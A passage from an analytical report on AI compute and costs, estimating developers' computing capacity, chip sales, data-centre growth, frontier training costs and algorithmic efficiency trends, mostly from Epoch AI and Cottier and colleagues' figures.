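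Compute used to answer queries also makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. A reasoning model can do better on hard problems by writing more before it answers, with no change to its training. Generating text takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. With 100 billion parameters and 10,000 tokens per answer, a billion answers take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens. Two rivals with equal training runs can therefore differ in capability because one has more compute to use on each answer.

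Developers use the same stock of chips for experiments, final training runs and serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments that fed into later development, and only a small part went to final training runs. A company's total capacity has a clear boundary and is harder to hide than the details of one training run, because it shows up in power use, buildings and chip sales.

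### OpenAI's capacity from its power use

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, and computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

Epoch converts power into capacity using H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this unit compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

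Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch converts OpenAI's power capacity into an equivalent number of H100 chips. Epoch divides the power OpenAI added each year among Nvidia's chip generations in proportion to Nvidia's sales at the time, weighted by each chip's power draw. It then divides each portion by the power per chip, including the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment, to get the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

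The amount of compute a gigawatt can power depends greatly on the mix of chips. Including supporting equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so one gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.2 million H100e.

This method puts OpenAI's compute at about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 384,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about 4.1x a year. The yearly growth is the product of a 3.1x increase in power and a gain of about 1.3x from better chips.

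The estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity rest on three power figures, which OpenAI rounded. A reported 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Because of rounding alone, power could have grown anywhere from 2.7x to 3.6x a year, and computing capacity therefore about 3.6x to 4.8x. Epoch AI also gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's numbers cover whole facilities, including cooling, which would make the true computing capacity smaller. The estimates probably also leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about 25%.

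Epoch checked its power-based estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of chips. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from power. The intervals overlap, and Epoch prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions. But capacity grew 4.5x in 2025 by the power method and only 3.2x by the spending method, which is a large difference for a model of competition.

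Capacity also says nothing directly about the size of a training run. The two are linked by a chain of shares:

**final-run compute = total capacity × share used for the run × running time × utilisation**

If OpenAI had used a tenth of its end-2025 computing capacity for 100 days, at 40% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, the training run would have used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's. With a third of its capacity, it could have reached 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Both shares are assumed for illustration. The calculation shows that OpenAI had enough chips for a run several times larger than the largest known one, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI did such a run.

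The split of compute between research and development and serving customers can also change from year to year. Suppose that research and development took two-thirds of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and half in 2025. If total capacity grew 4.5x, research and development compute would have grown only 3.4x. A modeller who uses total capacity to drive technical progress implicitly assumes that the split stays constant.

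### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over several years. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of four others from company accounts, press reports, satellite images and leaked documents. The table gives its median estimates in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

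| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth factor | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276–485) | 1,740 (1,250–2,190) | 4.5 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,580 (1,010–2,550) | 3.8 | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,720) | 5.7 | Power, as estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,640) | 4.0 | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
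| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 3.1 | Chips counted site by site |

Anthropic's growth factor is the highest and one of the least certain. For 2025, Epoch started with a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Because OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, Epoch widened its interval. Nobody had published a power figure for 2024, so Epoch used reported cloud spending and an assumed price per chip-hour. The growth factor therefore compares estimates from two methods, which disagreed by about 30% for OpenAI in 2024. If the errors in the two years are independent, a 90% interval for Anthropic's growth runs from about 3.4x to 9.5x.

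The evidence on how Anthropic's compute compares with OpenAI's also conflicts. Measured by power, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, but it spent only about 42% as much on cloud computing during the year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, which would mean it was closing the gap fast. It also uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, so it may get more compute for each dollar. Either explanation would reconcile the numbers, but they lead to different models of competition.

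Google DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate because Google also uses its AI chips for other purposes. Epoch estimates that Google owned almost 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and had installed about 69% of them. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the installed total, which gives 1.58 million H100 equivalents. The 35% and 57% figures are largely judgement, and for 2024 Epoch calls its assumed share "a fairly unprincipled guess".

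The same problem arises with Meta, which uses a large share of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory uses about half of the company's installed chips, with a range of 33% to 80%, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to measure, since most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, whose size the company has described in detail. Even so, Epoch AI gives two figures for the end of 2025, 635,000 H100 equivalents in its documentation and 615,000 in its launch announcement. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the other developers.

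These estimates are more reliable for roughly ranking developers by compute than for measuring each developer's growth rate. Anthropic almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI is very uncertain.

Compute can also move from one rival to another by contract. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, which would probably provide another 280,000 H100e. Models that assume each developer's compute grows smoothly, or that treat the chips a company owns as the chips it can use, cannot represent such transfers.

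The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Their share of the world total depends on how long buyers take to install new chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and they had half. OpenAI alone probably had 10–15%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total, but this can continue only until they use most of the world's compute.

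All five companies are American, so these estimates can't be used to calibrate a model of a race between countries. The customs and production records in Epoch AI's *AI chips* offer a rough alternative. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

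### The largest data centre

Large data centres are hard to conceal, and analysts can follow their construction in satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year.

The site with the most computing capacity has changed often. In the data behind the trend, Epoch AI ranks Colossus 1 first in September 2024, with 100,000 H100e. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites later took the lead, and Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 H100e in late May 2026. By November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, almost twice Prometheus's capacity in May. Because the record rises in jumps, a growth rate based on two years of records depends heavily on when the last big site opened.

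The size of the largest site is a rough guide to the largest possible training run, since chips in one place can exchange data quickly. Developers often use much less than the whole site. By late 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but it trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000. Several companies can also share a site, as SpaceXAI and Anthropic do at Colossus 2. Developers may also spread one run over several sites, so the run can be larger than any one site would allow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large computing clusters, lists as a limitation that a cluster's theoretical speed doesn't necessarily match its usefulness for large training runs.

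Individual data centres can be roughly compared across countries. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. This comparison covers only two sites, so it is little evidence of how much compute China or the United States could combine for one project.

### Chips sold worldwide

Chip sales give the broadest measure of compute. Companies such as Nvidia publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips of each type they sold. Epoch AI estimates these numbers by using the companies' comments to split revenue among chip types, then dividing each share by an estimated price per chip. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to an H100 to estimate the computing capacity sold.

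In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the chip capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October 2026, it reported growth of 2.5x a year since 2024, after roughly 6x in 2023. The new estimate is below the old interval. Over three years, 3.3x growth multiplies quarterly sales by 36 and 2.5x growth multiplies them by 16, so a modeller who used the older rate would project more than twice as much capacity.

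Most of the difference comes from fitting one straight line to the whole period. The slowdown was already visible in the data Epoch published in January. Total sales across chip types rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, or 5.9x. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they rose from 1.36 million to 3.89 million, or 2.9x. The fitted line combined the fast early growth with the slower growth that followed, so its 3.3x did not describe either period.

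Incomplete data for one quarter may also have affected the result. A line fitted to the quarterly totals gives 3.9x if it ends at the third quarter of 2025, the last complete one, and 3.4x if it includes the fourth, for which Epoch had only part of the sales. If Epoch included the fourth quarter, the missing sales, rather than an actual slowdown, pulled its estimate down towards the later growth rate.

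The interval of 2.7x to 4.1x gave little indication of this, because its calculation also assumed that sales followed one line. Plotting the gaps between the data and the line would have revealed the problem, because the gaps form a pattern. Sales are below the line early in 2023, rise above it in 2024 and then flatten out.

Splitting data at a point chosen after seeing it can produce false breaks, but this break has a plausible cause. Demand made a one-time jump after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, just as Nvidia was introducing the H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed again since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. However, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters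 of 2026, which is evidence against a slowdown.

Total installed capacity is a better measure of the compute available to rival developers than quarterly chip sales, because developers train on everything they have installed and sales measure only new capacity. Sales and installed capacity grow at the same rate only after sales have grown steadily for some time. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, while total capacity tripled.

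Every series in H100-equivalents compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but serving a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* justifies using 8-bit speed on the grounds that developers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic for both training and serving. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while capacity measured by 8-bit speed had grown 2.6x. In a model of competition for customers, counting H100-equivalents would understate the growth in capacity by almost half.

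### Which series for which variable

Training compute can grow 5x while chip sales grow 2.5x because the largest developers can take a rising share of the world's chips, use more of their own chips for a single run, and train for longer. Which growth rate to use in a model therefore depends on what its variable represents.

| Series | What it measures | Growth factor per year | Variable it can stand for |
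|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the top five language models | Training runs of known models, with few closed ones after early 2025 | 5 since 2020 | Size of the largest training runs, up to early 2025 |
| OpenAI's capacity | Compute for research, training and serving users | About 4, from 2023 to 2025 | Total compute of a leading developer |
| Capacity of five developers | The same, from mixed evidence | 3.1 to 5.7 in 2025 | Rivals' starting positions; their separate growth rates only with wide ranges |
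| Largest single data centre | Peak computing speed at one site | About 3.3 since August 2024 | Upper limit on a run at a single site |
| AI chips sold worldwide | New capacity for all users and purposes | About 2.5 since 2024 | Growth in the supply for which all rivals compete |

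## What does a frontier model cost, and how fast is the cost rising?

Training GPT-4 cost about $40 million if you count electricity and the value the hardware lost during the final training run, or about $800 million if you count the full price of the hardware. Estimates of how fast costs are growing range from 2.4x to 3.5x a year. Over five years, costs would grow about 80-fold at the lower rate and about 525-fold at the higher one.

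### Pricing a single training run

Both GPT-4 figures come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They started with 276 notable models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 41 that were among the ten largest by training compute when released. They also collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for buying and 90 for renting.

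Their preferred method treats a training run as using up part of the hardware's value. An AI chip loses value mainly because newer chips do more for the same money, so they assume its value falls as fast as chips improve. They set this rate, r, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means a chip loses 28% of its value each year. The calculation has two steps:

**value per chip at the start = purchase price per chip × 10^(−r × years since the chip became available)**

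**amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10**

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and r × ln 10 is 0.32. The second formula is a straight-line approximation that works well for runs of a few months.

For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia A100 chips, which sold for $15,000 each in 2020. Adding the rest of the server multiplies that price by 1.66, and adding the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600 per chip. At that price, $800 million buys about 26,000 chips. If they ran at a third of their peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4 would have taken 90 days. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the run would have started about 1.75 years after the first buyers received their A100s.

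| Step for GPT-4 | Result |
|---|---|
| Purchase price per chip, with its share of server and network | $30,600 |
| Number of chips that $800 million buys | 26,000 |
| Chip-hours at a third of peak speed | 56 million |
| Value per chip at the start of the run | $17,400 |
| Value lost during the run | $36 million |
| Total, if energy is 9% of it (the average across models) | about $40 million |

The total matches the published figure, but the match is a check on only the $40 million, because the number of chips was calculated from the $800 million. The match also depends on the assumed speed, since the total would be about $26 million at half of peak speed.

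The two costs differ twentyfold because most of the hardware's value was lost before the run or remained after it. By the formula, the hardware had already lost 43% of its original value when training started. The run used up another 4.5%, leaving OpenAI or its cloud provider with equipment worth about $420 million.

A100 prices fell more slowly than the formula assumes. Cottier and colleagues list the chip at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a drop of 17%, whereas the formula predicts a drop of almost half in two years. With the slower decline, the GPT-4 run would have used up only about $15 million of hardware value. Scarce chips hold their value, but whoever uses them gives up the rent that someone else would have paid, so the run could still have been expensive.

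The method also leaves out interest and the cost of the data centre building. At an assumed interest rate of 10% a year, hardware worth $455 million at the start of the run would add $11 million in interest over 90 days.

The second method avoids these problems by multiplying chip-hours by a cloud provider's rental price. On average, it gives costs about twice as high as the first method. For BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter language model that took 1.16 million A100-hours to train, Cottier and colleagues estimate $1.99 million from rental prices ($1.71 per chip-hour) and $0.8 million from depreciation and energy ($0.69 per chip-hour). At BLOOM's rental price, GPT-4's chip time would have cost about $96 million.

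Few developers have published enough information to test either method. For BLOOM, the project's grant and the final training run's share of its energy use imply that the run cost about $1.2 million, between the two methods' estimates. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, more than either the rental method's estimate of $1.5 million or the depreciation method's $0.7 million.

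Both are small models from 2022, so they are weak evidence about the cost of today's largest runs. For models that ran on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimated amortised cost. For GPT-4, that is $12 million to $160 million. The purchase price of the hardware is less uncertain, at $400 million to $1.6 billion.

### How fast the cost has grown

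Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time, using several definitions of cost. As with compute, an error that changes every estimate by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate, so the trend is more reliable than the individual cost estimates.

| Cost of frontier models since 2016 | Number of models | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
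| Amortised hardware plus energy | 41 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without models that ran on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Purchase of the hardware | 40 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.0 |

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 summary of an earlier version, gives the same 2.4x growth rate for 45 models, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The interval is wider because the confidence level is higher. Raising the depreciation parameter r from 0.14 to 0.3 increased the estimated costs by 30% on average but didn't significantly change their growth rate.

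Google's chips make a bigger difference. Google designs its own AI chips, TPUs, and doesn't sell them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated a price for each TPU by averaging its estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a GPU with similar performance, and got about $5,000 for every generation they studied. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the estimated cost growth from 2.4x to about 3x a year.

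These estimates also imply that rivals pay very different prices for compute. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost about $30 million for 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while GPT-4 cost about $40 million for 2.1 × 10^25, so Google paid less than a third as much per FLOP. The size of this advantage is very uncertain because the true cost of a TPU run could be five times higher or lower than estimated. But a model of AI competition that assumes every developer gets the same FLOP per dollar may be wrong about the competitor that makes its own chips.

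The highest growth rate is the 3.5x a year on Epoch AI's trends dashboard, but the dashboard lists no start date or interval for it. Epoch AI's page on training spending still gives 2.4x. The newest model with a cost estimate on that page is Grok 4, at $500 million in July 2025. If costs had grown from GPT-4's $40 million at 2.4x a year, a frontier run would have cost about $300 million by then, compared with about $730 million at 3.5x.

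The accounting identity from the first section is another way to check these cost growth rates. Growth of 3.5x a year fits it closely. If cost grew 2.4x a year, FLOP per dollar would have to grow 2.1x a year, much faster than any measured rate for chips, including Epoch's 1.49x.

Much of this mismatch comes from comparing different models and years. The 2.4x trend starts in 2016 and covers all kinds of AI, including game-playing systems and image models. The 5x trend starts in 2020 and covers only the five largest language models. Epoch's page on training spending lists both compute and cost for each model, so it can give both growth rates for a single group of models. It has 28 language models released since January 2020 that ranked among the five largest on the list at the time. Straight lines fitted to these models give the following rates:

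| Figures compared | Compute growth | Cost growth | Implied growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's compute trend and 2.4x cost trend | 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Epoch's compute trend and 3.5x cost trend | 5 | 3.5 | 1.43 |
| 28 largest language models since 2020 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| The same, without Google's 11 models | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.34 |

For the 28 models, the 90% interval for cost growth is about 3.1x to 4.9x, which includes 3.5x and excludes 2.4x. The choice of years and models is therefore enough to explain a rate as high as Epoch's 3.5x, though this doesn't show how Epoch arrived at it. The fit relies on Grok 4 as its only model from 2025, and without it cost growth falls to 3.6x. Some of the listed costs also look wrong. For example, Google's FLAN is listed at $200,000 for 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times as much compute per dollar as for Grok 4 four years later.

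Google's models also affect the implied growth in FLOP per dollar. They make up 8 of the 15 models released up to May 2022 but only 3 of the 13 released later. Because TPUs appear so cheap, the shift towards other developers' models makes chips seem to have improved less than they did.

Changes in number format explain some of the rest. The 0.14 orders of magnitude that Cottier and colleagues use for depreciation, or 1.38x a year, measures chip improvement in 32-bit arithmetic. Over the same years, developers switched to 16-bit arithmetic, and chip makers added special circuits for it. The prices and speeds that Cottier and colleagues list show how much this added:

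| Nvidia chip | Released | Number format | Billion FLOP per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 32-bit | 1.6 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16-bit | 3.3 |
| V100 | 2018 | 16-bit | 10.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 16-bit | 20.8 |

Performance per dollar rose 13-fold in five and a half years, or 1.6x a year. The largest jump, from the P100 to the V100, more than tripled it in under two years. A developer can switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic only once, so a trend starting in 2016 includes gains that are mostly absent from a trend starting in 2020.

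Chip performance per dollar doesn't improve smoothly either. Epoch AI found that it hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 1.49x annual improvement is the average over both periods. A developer that bought most of its chips just before the change got about half as much compute for its money as a rival that bought just after it. A model with smooth improvement leaves out the later buyer's advantage.

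If a model uses purchase cost instead of amortised cost, the identity needs another factor, training time, because running the same chips for longer gives more compute. Cottier and colleagues put growth in training time at 1.2x a year. Multiplying the 2.5x growth in purchase cost by 1.38 for better chips and 1.2 for longer runs gives 4.1x, close to the 4.2x growth in compute of the ten largest models since 2018.

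### Experiments and staff

Developers pay for experiments, failed attempts and research staff as well as the final training run. Cottier and colleagues' third method includes these costs, and they applied it to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. On that basis, the amortised hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3.

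That range is based on a few early cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone took 14% as much compute as the main run. OPT-175B's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of their largest run. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the total compute, so the total was about 2.7 times the compute of the final run.

Pay for research staff, including equity, accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing each of the four models. Hardware made up 47–64% and energy 2–6%. These percentages imply that GPT-4 cost between about $140 million and $190 million to develop. The staff figures are rough because Cottier and colleagues estimated them from lists of contributors. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of full-time hours on the project, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. They think Gemini's 49% is unusually high because Google credited 941 people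 and its TPUs kept the hardware cost low.

In newer company accounts, the staff share is near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI has figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their finances when they went public in January 2026. For every dollar spent on research compute in 2025, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Staff therefore made up 25% of the combined total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, although these figures cover all staff, not just researchers.

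The assumption about experiments has held up worse. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. It also estimates that renting the compute for the final training runs of the models OpenAI released from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 would have cost roughly $500 million, or about a tenth of R&D compute spending.

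GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these three ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

The R&D total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the end of the year. The reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed it was spread over two years and doubled the $1 billion. Final runs would be about 12% of R&D compute without that adjustment, and 8% with a three-year spread.

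Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D compute as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

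All three multiples are above the upper end of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed, partly because the figures cover different things. Cottier and colleagues counted the work behind one model, while these companies' R&D budgets also cover basic research, training data generated by other models, and models they never released. The multiples are also measured in dollars, and would be lower in FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

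MiniMax's lower multiple is also uncertain. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs would be about 12%. This is a lower bound because Denain and Wu couldn't remove those models' research costs.

The best-known low estimate of a model's cost leaves out almost all of this. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million. The figure covers only the rental of about 2.8 million chip-hours, at an assumed $2 each. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also omits staff and the purchase of the chips. If the final run made up the same share of R&D compute as at the three companies in the table, DeepSeek's R&D compute for V3 would have cost between $25 million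 and $58 million.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million can fairly be compared with a rental estimate for another model's final training run, such as the $390 million for GPT-4.5. Comparing it with OpenAI's yearly budget or the price of a data centre greatly exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage.

### What companies spend on compute now

Company accounts cover all of a developer's compute and are now more up to date than any estimate for a single model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. The growth rates in the first section, 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, are for this kind of spending.

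Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its figures support the 4x. Compute spending rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 3.8x, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An updated filing shows that compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than in the same months of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Together, these figures imply that Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, 4.8 times as much as a year earlier.

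Some of that increase may reflect higher prices. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded its supply. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. A modeller who assumed a steady price per chip-hour would therefore overestimate how much compute Anthropic gained.

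Anthropic's spending on research compute has grown faster than its total compute spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase of 4.9x. The cost of serving customers grew 2.3x over the same period. If a model of AI competition assumes that research compute drives progress, using the company-wide rate of about 4x would understate Anthropic's recent growth. However, the estimate includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, so not all of it is research.

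OpenAI's figures are less certain because it hasn't published a prospectus. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That would be growth of 2.7x a year from the estimated $6.8 billion for R&D and serving users in 2024, close to Epoch's 3x.

These figures can replace the hypothetical budgets at the start of the report. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, and OpenAI's will be about 1.7 times as large. If Anthropic's spending then grew 4x a year and OpenAI's grew 3x, Anthropic would catch up after about two years.

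A developer can't freely choose its compute budget each year, though most simple models assume it can. By November 2026, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. The $70 billion is more than three times the roughly $21 billion it spent on compute in the 12 months to September, if press estimates for the end of 2025 are right. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, but that it can leave its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A model that lets Anthropic cut spending as soon as a rival pulls ahead would allow faster cuts than its contracts do.

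### Choosing the right cost for a model

In a model of who can enter the race, the relevant cost is the money or credit a newcomer needs before it has a product. For a company that buys its own hardware, this is the purchase price. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, almost 50 times the price of GPT-4's hardware. A newcomer that rents avoids this payment but has to persuade suppliers that it can pay for years of capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Anthropic's expansion is weaker evidence about newcomers, because they don't have revenue comparable to the roughly $17 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

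The purchase price of chips doesn't matter to a developer that already owns them and is deciding whether to do one more training run. The extra run costs little more than electricity and wear if the chips would otherwise sit idle, or the rental price if the developer has to rent more.

A training run costs much more when the developer has to take chips away from paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. Using $500 million of that capacity for training could therefore have cost it up to $3.4 billion in revenue. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic turned away its least profitable customers first or rented replacement capacity. The same run can therefore cost a developer with many customers more than a rival with few, even if both pay the same price for chips.

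In a model of AI competition, the relevant cost of keeping pace with a rival is the whole research budget, including experiments and staff. A modeller who counted only final training runs would have put OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending at $500 million instead of $5 billion. The growth rate would still be right if final runs stayed at the same share of that spending, but testing this would require one company's shares over time, which nobody has published.

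The two-developer contest in the first section also requires that each budget be money the developer loses whether or not it wins the prize. The chips' purchase price overstates that loss, because the loser keeps the chips and can use them to serve customers, rent them out or train its next model. If OpenAI had owned GPT-4's hardware and lost the race, it would still have had equipment worth about $420 million by the depreciation formula. The loser can't recover what it spent on experiments and staff, the value its chips lost while in use, or the minimum payments on capacity it no longer needs.

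## How fast do better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs?

Developers need less training compute each year to get the same result, but researchers' estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60. Over three years, the lowest rate would cut the compute needed about fourfold, and the highest more than 200,000-fold.

Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. Estimates for pre-training alone mostly lie between 2x and 3x a year. Those that include post-training run from 3.5x to about 10x, with very wide ranges. The figures of 16x and above come from tracking the model that matches an old result with the least compute, which is different from measuring how fast the leading developers' own methods improve.

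### Published losses

The most widely used figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the joint work of Epoch and MIT researchers on which the "meek models" paper builds. They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

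**L = E + p / N^α + q / D^β**

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then add time, by assuming that each parameter and each token does more work every year:

**effective N = N × e^(n × years), effective D = D × e^(d × years)**

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If better algorithms increase effective parameters at a continuous annual rate n and effective data at a rate d, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. The compute needed to reach a given loss then halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

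To estimate n and d, they collected results, mostly from published papers, for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text. They had all the information they needed for about 231 of these models. They tried around 90 versions of the equation, testing how well each predicted the loss of a model left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

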